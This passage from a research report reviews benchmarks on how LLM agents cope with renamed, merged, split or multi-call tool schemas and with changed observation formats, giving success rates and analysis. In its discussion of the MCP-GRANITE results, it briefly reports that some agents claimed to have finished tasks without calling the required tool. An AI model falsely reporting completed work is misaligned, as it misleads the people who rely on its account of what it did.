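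Choosing the wrong tool caused about 89% of the failures in this family. In a separate test with 30 of these tasks, GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 with the altered names. When Zheng and colleagues put a readable alias next to each altered name, the model could tell the tools apart and solved all 30 tasks, while still calling the tools by their altered names.

The seven models' average success rate was 97.9% on clean tasks, 91.8% with an altered tool interface, 77.3% with altered requests, 68.8% with runtime faults and 45.5% with altered tool outputs. The lower averages are weak evidence about surface form, because many of the edits behind them remove facts. The hardest group deletes evidence from a tool's output, and a human annotator could recover at least part of the answer in only 7 of 20 heavily edited cases. When the user's request was only lightly edited, which includes paraphrasing, every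 model still had a success rate of at least 90%.

Each task needs only one call, so these results cannot show whether small misunderstandings build up over a long run. They are consistent with *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, which found that, for most models, tool names matter much less than how the tools are grouped.

### When a new name carries a new meaning

Developers already vary tool names and parameters widely. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined records of 367,174 tools offered through the Model Context Protocol. The 169 records named `send_email` used 78 different sets of parameters.

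Li and colleagues tested which details affect a model's choice of tool by offering five recent models several tools that could all do the job and differed in only one respect. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. When models chose among three tools, changing a tool's name had a statistically clear effect in only six of 30 combinations of model and task. Models often took the first tool on the list when the tools differed only in name, so the researchers rotated the order and corrected for position.

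Parameter names could matter much more. When the recipient field was named `recipient_id` in one of two email tools and `to` in the other, the models chose the tool with `recipient_id` only 1% to 10% of the time. When that field was named `receiver` instead, they chose the tool 35% to 51% of the time, closer to an even split. The word "receiver" did not appear in the users' requests, so the models were not just matching words. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` implies an identifier rather than an email address, which would make it a poor synonym for `to`.

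This experiment measures preference between working tools, so a model that avoids `recipient_id` when it has an alternative may use it correctly when it has none. The experiment still shows that renaming a single field can change a tool's meaning. *ToolRobustBench* and RoTBench keep a fixed link between each new name and the original function, but the new name may not suggest that function to a reader.

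The effect of parameter order is harder to assess. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), Xiong, Huang and colleagues changed the tool documentation in 600 recorded runs of GPT-3.5-Turbo and compared the new arguments with the original ones. Reordering the parameter descriptions left 20.7% of runs with a value that no longer fitted the task. Deleting the descriptions of required parameters did so in 19.0% of runs, and declaring the wrong data types in 46.0%. Since reordering removes no information, its similar result to deletion suggests that much of the 20% is ordinary variation between runs.

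### False descriptions, missing tools and longer instructions

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten recent models on longer tasks. They took 25 from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. For each task, they paired one clean run with twelve altered ones, all in the Codex CLI harness. Each alteration leaves out information, adds irrelevant material or introduces an error, and affects only one part of the input: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool declarations.

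On APEX-Agents the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0, and on Toolathlon from 25.0 to 18.4. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 88.0 to 47.0. Eight of the twelve kinds of alteration remove or falsify information, so the drops do not measure sensitivity to wording.

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues separated the edits to tool declarations by type:

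| Edit | Effect on information | Cases | Drop in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a description | A false statement replaces a true one | 19 | 21.1 |
| Shorten a list of allowed values | The agent no longer sees an action it may need | 6 | 16.7 |
| Add a fake tool | True facts remain, with a false option beside them | 23 | 4.3 |
| Remove a tool | The agent loses a declared action | 19 | 5.3 |

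Replacing a description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. But the new descriptions changed the meaning as well as the wording, so this result doesn't show strong sensitivity to wording. One description falsely claims that `read_text_file` can open only certain types of file, and an agent that believes this will sensibly avoid the tool for other files. Xu and colleagues point out that the tool still works and returns no error, so nothing alerts the agent to the mistake. A missing tool is easier to notice and work around.

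The groups are also small, and each condition was run only once. The drops amount to about four tasks for replaced descriptions and one task in each of the other groups. A test of reliance on wording would need to replace the descriptions with accurate paraphrases.

The edits to written procedures raise a similar problem, because some drop a necessary step and others misname a tool, which is more than rewording. But one type keeps every true fact and adds at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials, tool lists or repeated instructions. Across the five models with complete results, such additions, in procedures and elsewhere, did more harm on APEX-Agents than missing or false information did. An agent can therefore do worse even when its prompt still contains all the facts. However, these additions give the agent more to read and sort through, while FormatSpread changed only spacing and punctuation.

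### Three explanations for a renaming loss

If an agent's score falls after someone renames its tools, the agent may still be sending the names it learned in agent training, such as `click`. Or the model may have learned in pretraining to associate certain kinds of names with certain actions, so it struggles with a strange name even when a description explains it. The old name may also have contained useful information that the description left out.

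Synonyms and opaque identifiers, such as `func_17`, help to separate these explanations, especially if the researcher also varies the quality of the descriptions. In its simplest form, each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Clear synonym | Opaque name, full description | Opaque name, thin description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from agent training | Falls | Falls | Falls |
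| Word associations from pretraining | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| Loss of a helpful label | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Reliance on familiar wording best explains why AgentLM's performance dropped sharply in Gu and colleagues' WebShop test when words were replaced with synonyms, a change other models handled. Results from the light edits in *ToolRobustBench* suggest that recent general models don't rely on wording in this way, at least in tasks with one tool call.

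Some small models seem to rely on tool names partly because of pretraining. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) renamed 15 tools to `tool_00` through `tool_14` but kept their descriptions and parameters. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80% accuracy. The base version, which has had only pretraining, fell from 73% to 47%, so agent training cannot explain its drop. Qwen 3 4B, which is the same size, stayed at 100%.

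The effect of renaming tools can depend on what else the prompt contains. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced the names of functions and arguments with uninformative ones in three sets of tasks. Performance dropped by only about 3% in the set whose tools had detailed descriptions, but fell to nearly zero in the other two, which had generic tools and descriptions that were harder to interpret.

Replacing words in tool names with synonyms can help distinguish habit from understanding only if the new names keep the same meaning. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces the first word of each tool name. Changing `compute_vegetation_mask` to `derive_vegetation_mask` keeps the meaning, but the same scheme changes "zoom" to "widen", which could suggest the opposite action. If performance drops after such a change, the agent might appear to be relying on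 habit when it had understood the new name and been misled by it.

An agent's mistakes also suggest why it failed. An agent that keeps sending a tool's old name, as Gu and colleagues' did, is acting out of habit. One that picks the wrong tool from the list, as in most of the failures Zheng and colleagues saw after altering the tool interface, probably couldn't tell the tools apart. Invented names are harder to explain. Lee and colleagues attribute the ones they found to pretraining, but Llama3.1-8B also learned to use tools in later training, and either stage could produce a plausible name that isn't on the list.

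## Do agents fail when the same tools are grouped or sequenced differently?

Developers can also combine several tools into one, split one into several, or spread a single action over several calls. These changes can hurt performance much more than renaming tools does. Some models that solve over three-quarters of a set of tasks with separate tools solve almost none with one combined tool, while other models' scores drop by only a point.

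### Rewriting a schema without changing its actions

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* tests many such changes on the same tasks. It starts from an environment with an original tool schema $S_0$. Each call in that schema corresponds to a *native action*, which is a record of the operation and its arguments. Nine operators rewrite $S_0$ into variants $S_i$. For each variant, an adapter translates the agent's calls back into native actions:

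$$D_i : \tau_i \mapsto (a_1, \ldots, a_K),$$

where $\tau_i$ is the sequence of calls the agent made under $S_i$ and $a_1, \ldots, a_K$ are the native actions those calls amount to.

"Native" here means the environment's original schema, not an interface a model was trained on. The researchers wrote the tools themselves, so the models are unlikely to have practised with these exact schemas.

The calls below apply the study's templates to a made-up order.

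| Schema | What the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Native | `modify_order { id: "W17", item: "lamp", quantity: 2 }` |
| Merged | `execute { operation: "modify_order", modify_order::id: "W17", modify_order::item: "lamp", modify_order::quantity: 2 }` |
| Transaction, call 1 | `begin_modify_order { }`, which returns the handle `t1` |
| Transaction, call 2 | `set_modify_order_id { txn_id: "t1", id: "W17" }` |
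| Transaction, call 3 | `set_modify_order_item { txn_id: "t1", item: "lamp" }` |
| Transaction, call 4 | `set_modify_order_quantity { txn_id: "t1", quantity: 2 }` |
| Transaction, call 5 | `commit_modify_order { txn_id: "t1" }` |

All three versions decode to the same native action. Different sequences of calls can also decode to the same action, since the agent may set the quantity before or after the item. The order doesn't change until the final call commits the transaction.

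The nine operators fall into three families:

| Family | Operator | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool set | Merge | Puts several functions into one tool, with an argument that selects among them |
| | Split | Divides a tool by the value of an argument, for example into `set_thermostat_mode_heat` and `set_thermostat_mode_cool` |
| Single tool | Nest | Wraps a tool's arguments in one object |
| | Rename | Adds a prefix to the name or replaces it with an opaque string |
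| | Strip | Deletes the descriptions |
| | Reorder | Changes the order of the arguments |
| Several calls | Transaction | Opens a transaction, writes each argument separately and commits |
| | Reference resolution | Makes the agent exchange a value for a handle before using it |
| | Schema discovery | Hides the functions and their arguments until the agent asks for them |

Before any model is tested, a validator rewrites a task's correct native actions as calls under the new schema and runs them. The variant passes if the adapter recovers the same actions and the environment reaches the same final state. About 50,000 checks caught three programming errors before the models ran and none afterwards. Passing shows that a correct sequence of calls exists, but not that it is as easy to work out under the new schema as under the old one.

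The tasks are 2,748 requests in 12 domains, such as thermostats, car navigation and calendars. The domains have 168 operations in total, and each request needs one to six native actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote the requests in everyday language and added distracting remarks without changing the required actions. A run succeeds only if the agent carries out exactly the required actions. If a call breaks the current schema, the environment returns an error and the agent can try again.

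Nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families attempted every task under all 32 schemas, including the original. Two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted them under 13. Across repeated runs of two of the open models with different seeds, scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 points, so differences of tens of points are not noise.

### Merging and splitting

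Putting all of a domain's functions into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, according to the paper's text, but its table of individual losses gives a median of 17. Neither median is typical of the models, because four lost 5 points or less and three lost more than 40.

The loss also depends on how the merged tool takes its arguments. The *flat* form, shown above, labels each argument with its function. The *nested* form puts all functions' arguments in one shared object. The *union* form has a separate object for each function, and the agent selects a function by filling in its object.

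| Model | Native success (%) | Flat (change in points) | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77 | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77 | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |
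| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83 | −4 | −61 | −6 |

The newest models, from the Qwen3.5 family, handled the flat and union forms well but lost over 60 points with the nested one. Missing information may partly explain the drop. In the study's thermostat example, the nested object lists every argument of every function without showing which function takes which, so the agent has to guess or learn from error messages. The validator cannot detect this problem because it already has the right arguments. Missing labels may not explain the whole drop, though, since the Qwen3.5 models still lost about 40 points when each merged tool held only about two related functions, which leaves much less to confuse.

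Splitting tools did little harm to most models, even in a version with more than ten times as many tools as the original. Nesting one tool's arguments, reordering them or deleting descriptions changed each model's score by at most 4 points. Opaque names cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed every other model's score by 3 points or less.

When developers merge tools, their choice of which functions to group together affects how well agents perform. In one test, the researchers distributed all 168 functions among 12 merged tools with uninformative names such as `group_01`. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60% of tasks when each tool held the functions of one domain, and 14% when the functions were mixed at random. Seven of the eight models tested did better with the domain-based groups, by 6 to 46 points. Giving the domain-based tools meaningful names raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by only about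 a point.

Both closed models' scores varied by 32 points between schemas, but some of this may be due to the number of functions listed rather than their grouping, since a longer list gives any agent more to search. Both models did worst under the variants that list the functions of all 12 domains, while the original schema lists only the 13 to 18 functions of the relevant domain. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 71% when it saw all 168 functions under their usual names, and adding prefixes to the names lowered it by only one more point.

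Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, also found that a single tool works badly, though some merging helped. They offered the same functions to nine small models, which ran on local hardware, as eight to ten tools, four, two or one. Over 8,748 runs in simulated settings such as homes, warehouses and hospitals, the results were:

| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Accuracy of arguments | Runs without any tool call |
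|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Eight of the nine models did best with four tools. With a single tool, some agents claimed to have finished when they hadn't called it, and others called tools that weren't in the schema.

### The right action in the wrong form

A model can fail with a merged tool by choosing the wrong action or by expressing the right one incorrectly. For example, it might call `modify_order` with the right arguments when the schema offers only `execute`. The environment rejects the call, even though the intended action is clear.

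To separate these cases, *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* reran the tests with a more lenient adapter, which let the environment execute calls that broke the schema but still decoded to a native action. The resulting increase in success is the *schema-form gap*. With one flat merged tool per domain, the gap was 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38 for Qwen3-4B, nearly all of the 70 and 41 points they had lost. Qwen3-4B usually called the original function by name, and the environment rejected 66% of its calls.

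These models mostly chose the right actions. Their mistake looks like a habit from training, but they probably weren't recalling these particular tools, which the researchers wrote for the study. The merged schema still lists the original function names as values of the `operation` argument, and a model used to calling functions directly could read a name there and call it. This suggests that the models rely on a general convention that each function is its own tool.

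Two further tests support this reading. Forcing only the first call to follow the schema raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate from 7% to 74%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to explain how to use the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 28 points.

Gemma-4-12B failed for a different reason. It lost all 79 points with the flat merged tool, but had almost no schema-form gap. It kept retrying or asking for clarification until it ran out of turns with every kind of merged tool that had an `operation` argument. It lost only 3 points with the union form, which has no such argument.

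The schema-form gap is not an exact share of the loss, because executing a faulty call also removes an error message that might have helped the agent. Qwen2.5-14B's success was 13 points higher if the environment rejected faulty calls and let the model retry than if it executed them, when the model saw all 168 functions merged into 12 tools, one per domain. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap with the fully merged tool was 24 points, larger than its original loss of 17.

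The researchers also used automatic rules to sort failed runs into seven kinds. An agent could loop until the turn limit, break the transaction protocol, get stuck after a rejected call, use a merged tool from the wrong group, skip required actions, take extra ones, or carry out the right actions with wrong values. The kind of failure tended to depend on the schema. With fully merged tools, agents mostly got stuck after rejections. With transactions, they lost or misused handles, and with schema discovery, they passed wrong argument values that raised no error.

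These labels are better evidence about overall patterns than about single runs. Three language models labelled 150 of the failures without seeing the automatic labels, and at least two of them agreed in 88% of cases. In those cases, excluding two kinds of failure that the models had no way to recognise, the majority label matched the automatic one 77% of the time.

### When one action takes several calls

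Protocols that spread an action over several calls caused the largest losses. Qwen3-4B solved 77% of tasks with the original schema, 28% with transactions and 7% with schema discovery. Most other older models also did very badly under at least one of these protocols, while the two Qwen3.5 models stayed between 75% and 84%.

There is a good case for treating these as the same tasks, because the user makes the same request, the same native actions satisfy it, and a simple program could translate between the schemas. Extra calls don't necessarily cause failures. Models that could handle reference resolution, which adds a call to look up a handle, did at least as well with it as with the original schema.

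But the agent has to make more calls, and it can make a mistake on any of them. An average request needs 2.8 native actions with 2.4 arguments each. With transactions, every action takes an opening call, a call for each argument and a commit, so the average request needs about 12 calls. Qwen3-4B originally scored 77%. If every call had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 91%. Twelve such calls would all succeed about a third of the time, which is close to the 28% it scored with transactions.

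The same calculation for Qwen3.5-27B predicts a fall from 84% to just under 50%, far below its actual score. Its assumption is crude, because writing one argument is easier than making a complete call and agents can retry rejected calls. The estimate shows that length alone could cause a large loss, even if an agent does not depend on a familiar schema. But the newer models' results show that extra calls can have very little effect on scores.

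A one-sentence explanation telling Qwen3-4B to first look up the functions and arguments raised its success on schema discovery by 45 points, so much of its loss there came from not following an unfamiliar convention. The explanation for transactions added only 6 points, perhaps because the model still had to carry a handle correctly through many steps even when it knew the rules.

Length cannot explain every loss. The study also tested the three interface choices for customer-service tasks described at the start of this report. For Qwen3-4B, moving a company rule beside its tool made no difference, listing only the currently allowed changes raised success by 8.8 points, and replacing one combined lookup with a chain of three lowered success by 86.1 points. The model must have solved at least 86% of tasks with the combined lookup and at most 14% with the chain. If each of the two extra lookups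 were only as reliable as the whole original task, it should still have solved about 64%.

Merging tools can also change how many calls a task needs. In a home-security task from MCP-GRANITE, the agent needs eight calls with the most detailed tool set but three with the four-tool set, because a single call can put a room into night mode. The four-tool set may do better partly because each call does more. The two-tool and one-tool versions both need five calls in that example, so comparing their completion rates over all tasks, 42% and 36%, is a fairer measure of the effect of grouping.

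A protocol that requires more calls can make a task harder even if the goal stays the same. A drop in performance under such a protocol counts as structural reliance only after allowing for the extra work, for example by comparing it with performance on a familiar interface that needs the same number of dependent calls. Merging tools under the flat form is a cleaner test because each action still takes one call and each argument keeps its label.

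### Other benchmarks and cheaper tests

To check the results outside their own environment, the researchers placed a proxy between the agent and four existing benchmarks. τ²-bench covers customer service, BFCL function calling, AutomationBench workplace software, and MCP-Atlas tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The proxy showed the agent a rewritten schema and translated its calls back into the benchmark's own tools. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B:

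| Benchmark | Native score | Fully merged (change in points) | One merged tool per class | Transaction | Reordered arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 78 | −16 | −2 | −10 | −6 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 47 | −30 | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| BFCL | 73 | −67 | −41 | −3 | −1 |
| AutomationBench | 53 | −44 | −29 | −4 | −1 |
| MCP-Atlas | 54 | −26 | −40 | +1 | −5 |

Merging again did much more harm than reordering arguments. The airline results are the least certain because they come from 50 tasks and have a standard error of 6 to 7 points.

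The sizes of these losses aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the proxy dropped bad calls. In the first environment, Qwen3.5-27B received an error message after a bad call and could correct it, and it lost only a point with a flat merged tool. Some of the larger losses may therefore come from having no chance to recover, which is itself part of the harness.

Running a full benchmark under every candidate schema takes a lot of compute, so the study also tested methods that need less to predict which schemas would be hard for a model. It used rank correlation to compare each method's ranking of the schemas with their ranking by full benchmark score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.

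| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to correct calls for simple instructions | 0.52 |
| Share of 36 simple instructions on which the model follows the schema | 0.57 |
| Score on 36 actual tasks | 0.72 |
| Score on 100 actual tasks | 0.81 |
| Score on 800 actual tasks | 0.92 |

The first two methods use instructions generated from the schema and need no real tasks. They don't reliably predict task performance, because a model can follow a protocol in isolation but stop following it in a longer task. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction protocol in 97% of simple tests but solved only 28% of the tasks that used it. Qwen2.5-32B failed nearly all the simple tests but solved 77% of the tasks. Single-call tests such as *ToolRobustBench* may be misleading in the same way.

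### Coding agents with the same powers

In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on coding agents and found little change in average success. They gave three models 65 software issues from SWE-bench Live, a benchmark built from real code repositories, and ran each model ten times per issue with each of six sets of tools, for 11,700 runs in total.

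The basic set had only bash, a command-line shell. Four others each combined bash with simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files; a search tool that takes plain-language questions; a notepad; or a list for tracking hypotheses. In the sixth set, the agent wrote Python code instead of using bash. The researchers tried to keep the agents' capabilities the same across all six sets. They inspected 100 of the Python actions and matched 97 to things agents already did through bash.

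For each model, the six sets led to broadly similar shares of solved issues. Consistency changed more. Xu and colleagues measured it with pass^k, the chance that $k$ attempts at the same issue all succeed. If $c$ of $n$ attempts at an issue succeeded, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

An agent that solves half the issues every time and an agent that solves each issue half the time have the same average success rate, but pass^5 is 50% for the first and about 3% for the second.

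With the simple file tools, Qwen3Coder-30B's pass^5 rose from 4.6% to 10.6%, and its pass^9 from 2.0% to 9.4%. Kimi K2.5's pass^5 rose only from 29.0% to 30.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 29.6% to 31.3%. The gains for the two open-weight models persisted when Xu and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 30. Qwen3Coder-30B may have gained more because the file tools reduced its mistakes. In an average run with bash alone, it made 1.64 edits that broke the code and 0.96 calls with faulty syntax. With the file tools, these fell to 0.19 and 0.01. The stronger models seldom made such mistakes even with bash alone.

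Agents also took fewer steps with Python, because they could combine several operations in one block of code. The average run fell from 77 steps to 46 for Qwen3Coder-30B, from 65 to 47 for Kimi and from 80 to 55 for Sonnet. The simple file tools reduced input tokens by 32% for Qwen3Coder-30B but raised them by 20% for the other two models, which had been packing several operations into each bash command and now spread them over more steps. On 72 further coding tasks, the two open-weight models again became more consistent with the file tools and usually needed fewer steps with Python.

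The steady averages are weaker evidence against structural reliance than they may seem, because five of the six sets include bash, so an agent that couldn't use a new tool could go back to the shell. Agents in the other study couldn't go back to the original calls, because the merged schemas removed them and any attempt to use them was rejected. Only the Python set removed bash. Average success stayed similar with that set, but pass^5 fell by 1.3 to 3.0 points for all three models. Coding models have also been trained on a lot of Python, so the test doesn't show how they would perform without any familiar way to act.

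## How can one tell whether two formats carry the same information?

A program can check that a new tool schema allows the same actions as the old one, but it is harder to check that two observation formats carry the same information. Suppose an agent that has always worked from accessibility trees gets screenshots instead, and its score falls. The screenshots may omit something it needs, such as the end of a long list. They may show everything but make some of it harder to extract, such as a price in small print. Or the agent may have learned habits that work only with trees. All three problems lower the score, but only the third counts as structural reliance.

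### Reversible, sufficient and lossy swaps

A swap is *reversible* if a program can translate each format into the other without loss. For example, a short script could convert Playwright's line for a "Submit" button, `- button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, to `{"role": "button", "name": "Submit", "ref": "e12"}` and back.

A swap is *sufficient for the task* if it loses details but none that the task needs. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that took up more than 100 lines of HTML, mostly nested containers and styling, but only two lines of accessibility tree. Nobody could rebuild the HTML from those two lines, but they include the field's label and type, mark it as required, and provide a reference the agent can use to type into it.

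A format swap is *lossy* if it removes something the task needs. For example, if a developer never labelled a page's five icon buttons, the accessibility tree lists five buttons without names. An agent that has to delete a file then can't tell which one has the bin icon.

Whether a swap loses information the agent needs depends on the task. The two-line version of the weight field would be useless to an agent that had to report the colour of the label. It also depends on which actions are available. A screenshot omits the bottom of a long page, but an agent that can scroll can recover the missing part by taking extra steps.

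### Information that a particular model can use

Even a reversible change of format can make a task harder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, they carry as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But they are almost useless to any real reader. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, which represents what a reader with limited power can compute.

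Let $X$ be the observation and $Y$ the correct next action. A predictor $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$ takes an observation $x$ and assigns each action $y$ a probability $f[x](y)$. The uncertainty left for the best predictor in the set is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right],$$

and the *usable information* in $X$ is the amount by which seeing it reduces that uncertainty:

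$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no observation.

Suppose an agent must press one of four buttons, each equally likely to be the right one. With no observation, its uncertainty is 2 bits. If the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ gives the right button a probability of 0.9 when given a tree, 0.15 bits of uncertainty remain, so the tree holds 1.85 bits of usable information. If the best predictor reaches only 0.5 with a screenshot, the screenshot holds 1 bit of usable information. A predictor with no limits might get the full 2 bits from either format.

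Processing, such as decryption, can also increase usable information. It creates no new information but can make existing information more usable (*Data Checklist*, 2024). This is why an accessibility tree can help a model even though the browser builds it from the page's own code. For a single case, usable information can even be negative, meaning that the model would do better by ignoring the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026).

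The definition picks the best predictor separately for each format, whereas an agent is a single predictor $f$ that may be far from the best with an unfamiliar format. Its average loss, $L_f(X) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 f[x](y)]$, therefore has three parts:

$$L_f(X) = \underbrace{H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{missing}} + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X)}_{\text{hard to extract}} + \underbrace{L_f(X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{agent's own shortfall}}$$

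Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that even an unlimited reader would have. If the agent relied on the old format, its own shortfall would rise when the format changed. Suppose that with trees the agent gives the right button a probability of 0.9, matching the best predictor, but with screenshots it gives only 0.25. Its loss rises from 0.15 to 2 bits, with 0.85 bits of the increase due to the greater difficulty of screenshots and 1 bit due to the agent's own shortfall. Success rates don't divide as exactly, but researchers can use experiments to estimate the same three parts.

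### What real formats leave out

Each of the common observation formats can omit something that a task needs:

| Format | Possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Names of unlabelled elements | An icon button without a description |
| | Content drawn on a canvas | The cells of a spreadsheet in Google Sheets |
| | Which element lies on top | A button hidden behind an open dialog |
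| Screenshot | Content outside the visible area | The bottom of a long page |
| | Hidden attributes | The address behind a link, or the options in a closed menu |
| HTML | Everything past a token limit | Help text at the end of the page's code |
| | The contents of images and canvases | A price that appears only in a picture |

A canvas is an area that a page's code draws on directly, so the browser has no separate elements to list. Vardanyan names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as sites that mainly use canvases. He also notes that some sites put tooltips and help text at the end of the page's code, where a token limit would cut them off first.

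The harness can cause further losses of information. *Tactile* (2026) describes a computer-use system built on accessibility trees. These can have thousands of entries, so the system shortens the list before the model sees it, which can remove elements that become relevant later in the task.

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that many elements lack descriptions in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to build phone agents. Of the elements that needed a description, 17.7% had one in Rico, collected in 2017, and 57.3% had one in AndroidControl, collected in 2024. In AndroidControl, only 27.2% of input controls, such as text fields and switches, had a description, or 31.0% if hint text in empty fields is counted. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because some of the undescribed images are decorative and don't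 need a description.

These figures don't show how often a task becomes impossible. An agent may identify a nameless button from the text around it, and tasks tend to involve better-labelled elements. Among tappable graphics with no text, 70.0% of those that people touched while demonstrating tasks had a description, 9.0 percentage points more than among the untouched ones on the same screens. The other 30% had none, so replacing screenshots with trees could lose information in many AndroidControl tasks.

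Websites have similar gaps. WebAIM (2025), which studies web accessibility, ran an automatic checker on a million home pages and found that 34.2% of form inputs had no proper label and 18.5% of images had no alternative text. It also found at least one empty button on 29.6% of pages and at least one missing form label on 48.2%. The share of pages with a missing form label rose to 51% in the 2026 survey, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*.

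### Controls and what they rule out

Several controls can help to find the cause of a drop:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Translate the new format back into the old one and rerun the agent | Missing information, if the score recovers |
| Have a person or script solve the task from the new format alone | Missing information, if they succeed |
| Give the same words as tokens and as an image | Differences in wording or content |
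| Give both formats the same number of tokens | An effect of length alone |
| Keep only tasks that are solvable in both formats | Missing information in the remaining tasks |

The result of a round-trip conversion depends on the quality of the converter. In *VISTA-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,500 questions both as text and as images of the same text. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with text and 52.3% with images. The researchers then used optical character recognition (OCR) software to turn the images back into text for the model. It scored 33.2% with text from Tesseract and 56.0% with text from a better program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. The Tesseract score alone might have suggested that the images had lost much of the content.

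The model received the questions as text tokens both before and after the round trip, so the remaining loss of 3.1 points probably reflects what the OCR software misread or dropped, such as the layout of a formula. Liu and colleagues instead see the loss as evidence that recognition errors cannot explain the whole gap between text and images.

A translator can also add information. A language model asked to describe an unlabelled icon may guess its purpose from the rest of the page. The round trip would then succeed even though the format did not contain the icon's purpose.

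A person working from the new format can make the same kind of guess. A script is stricter because it uses only the information its rules extract, though it may fail just because those rules are incomplete. Both must start from the observations, unlike the validator for tool schemas, which starts from the correct actions.

A researcher who controls for length by limiting HTML and trees to the same number of tokens may cut off part of the HTML, turning a sufficient format into a lossy one. It's safer to show both in full and pad the shorter one with irrelevant material, so that any harm from length affects both.

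To filter tasks, researchers need someone or something other than the tested agent to decide which are solvable. If they kept only the tasks that the agent solved in both formats, they would remove every loss they wanted to measure.

### Text given as an image

A legible image of a paragraph contains the same words as the paragraph, so if a model performs worse on the image, missing information is unlikely to be the cause. The drop varies widely between models. On VISTA-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.6 points when questions were shown as images instead of text, while GPT-5.2 lost 11.7.

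Studies disagree even about the same model. GPT-5.2 lost 13.0 points on the part of VISTA-Bench that draws on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of only 1.4 points on MMLU. The two studies rendered the text differently, and in tests by Sun and colleagues, changing the font alone moved accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font doing the most harm.

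Sun and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model solved 93.6% of the problems as text and 30.7% as images. When it first copied out the text of each image and then answered from the copy in a separate call, it solved 94.8%. The images therefore contained everything it needed, and it could read them. But its answers averaged 618 characters with text and 32 with images, so it mostly skipped the working when given images.

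They then fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to text problems, paired with images of those problems. Its score with images rose to 92.7%, while its score with text hardly changed, at 94.1%, so a general improvement in maths is an unlikely explanation. Fine-tuning on MMLU questions instead also reduced the gap between text and image scores on GSM8K, from 62.9 points to 8.6. Training removed most of the original drop, so missing information can't explain most of it. The drop looks much more like reliance, because the model's habit of working through problems depended on receiving them as text.

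Images can also raise scores. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% when given the papers' text and 77.3% when given images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues think this is because such models see many real documents in training.

In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in 1,516 MMLU questions with pictures of the things those words named, such as playing cards for "cards". Accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 points across 42 models.

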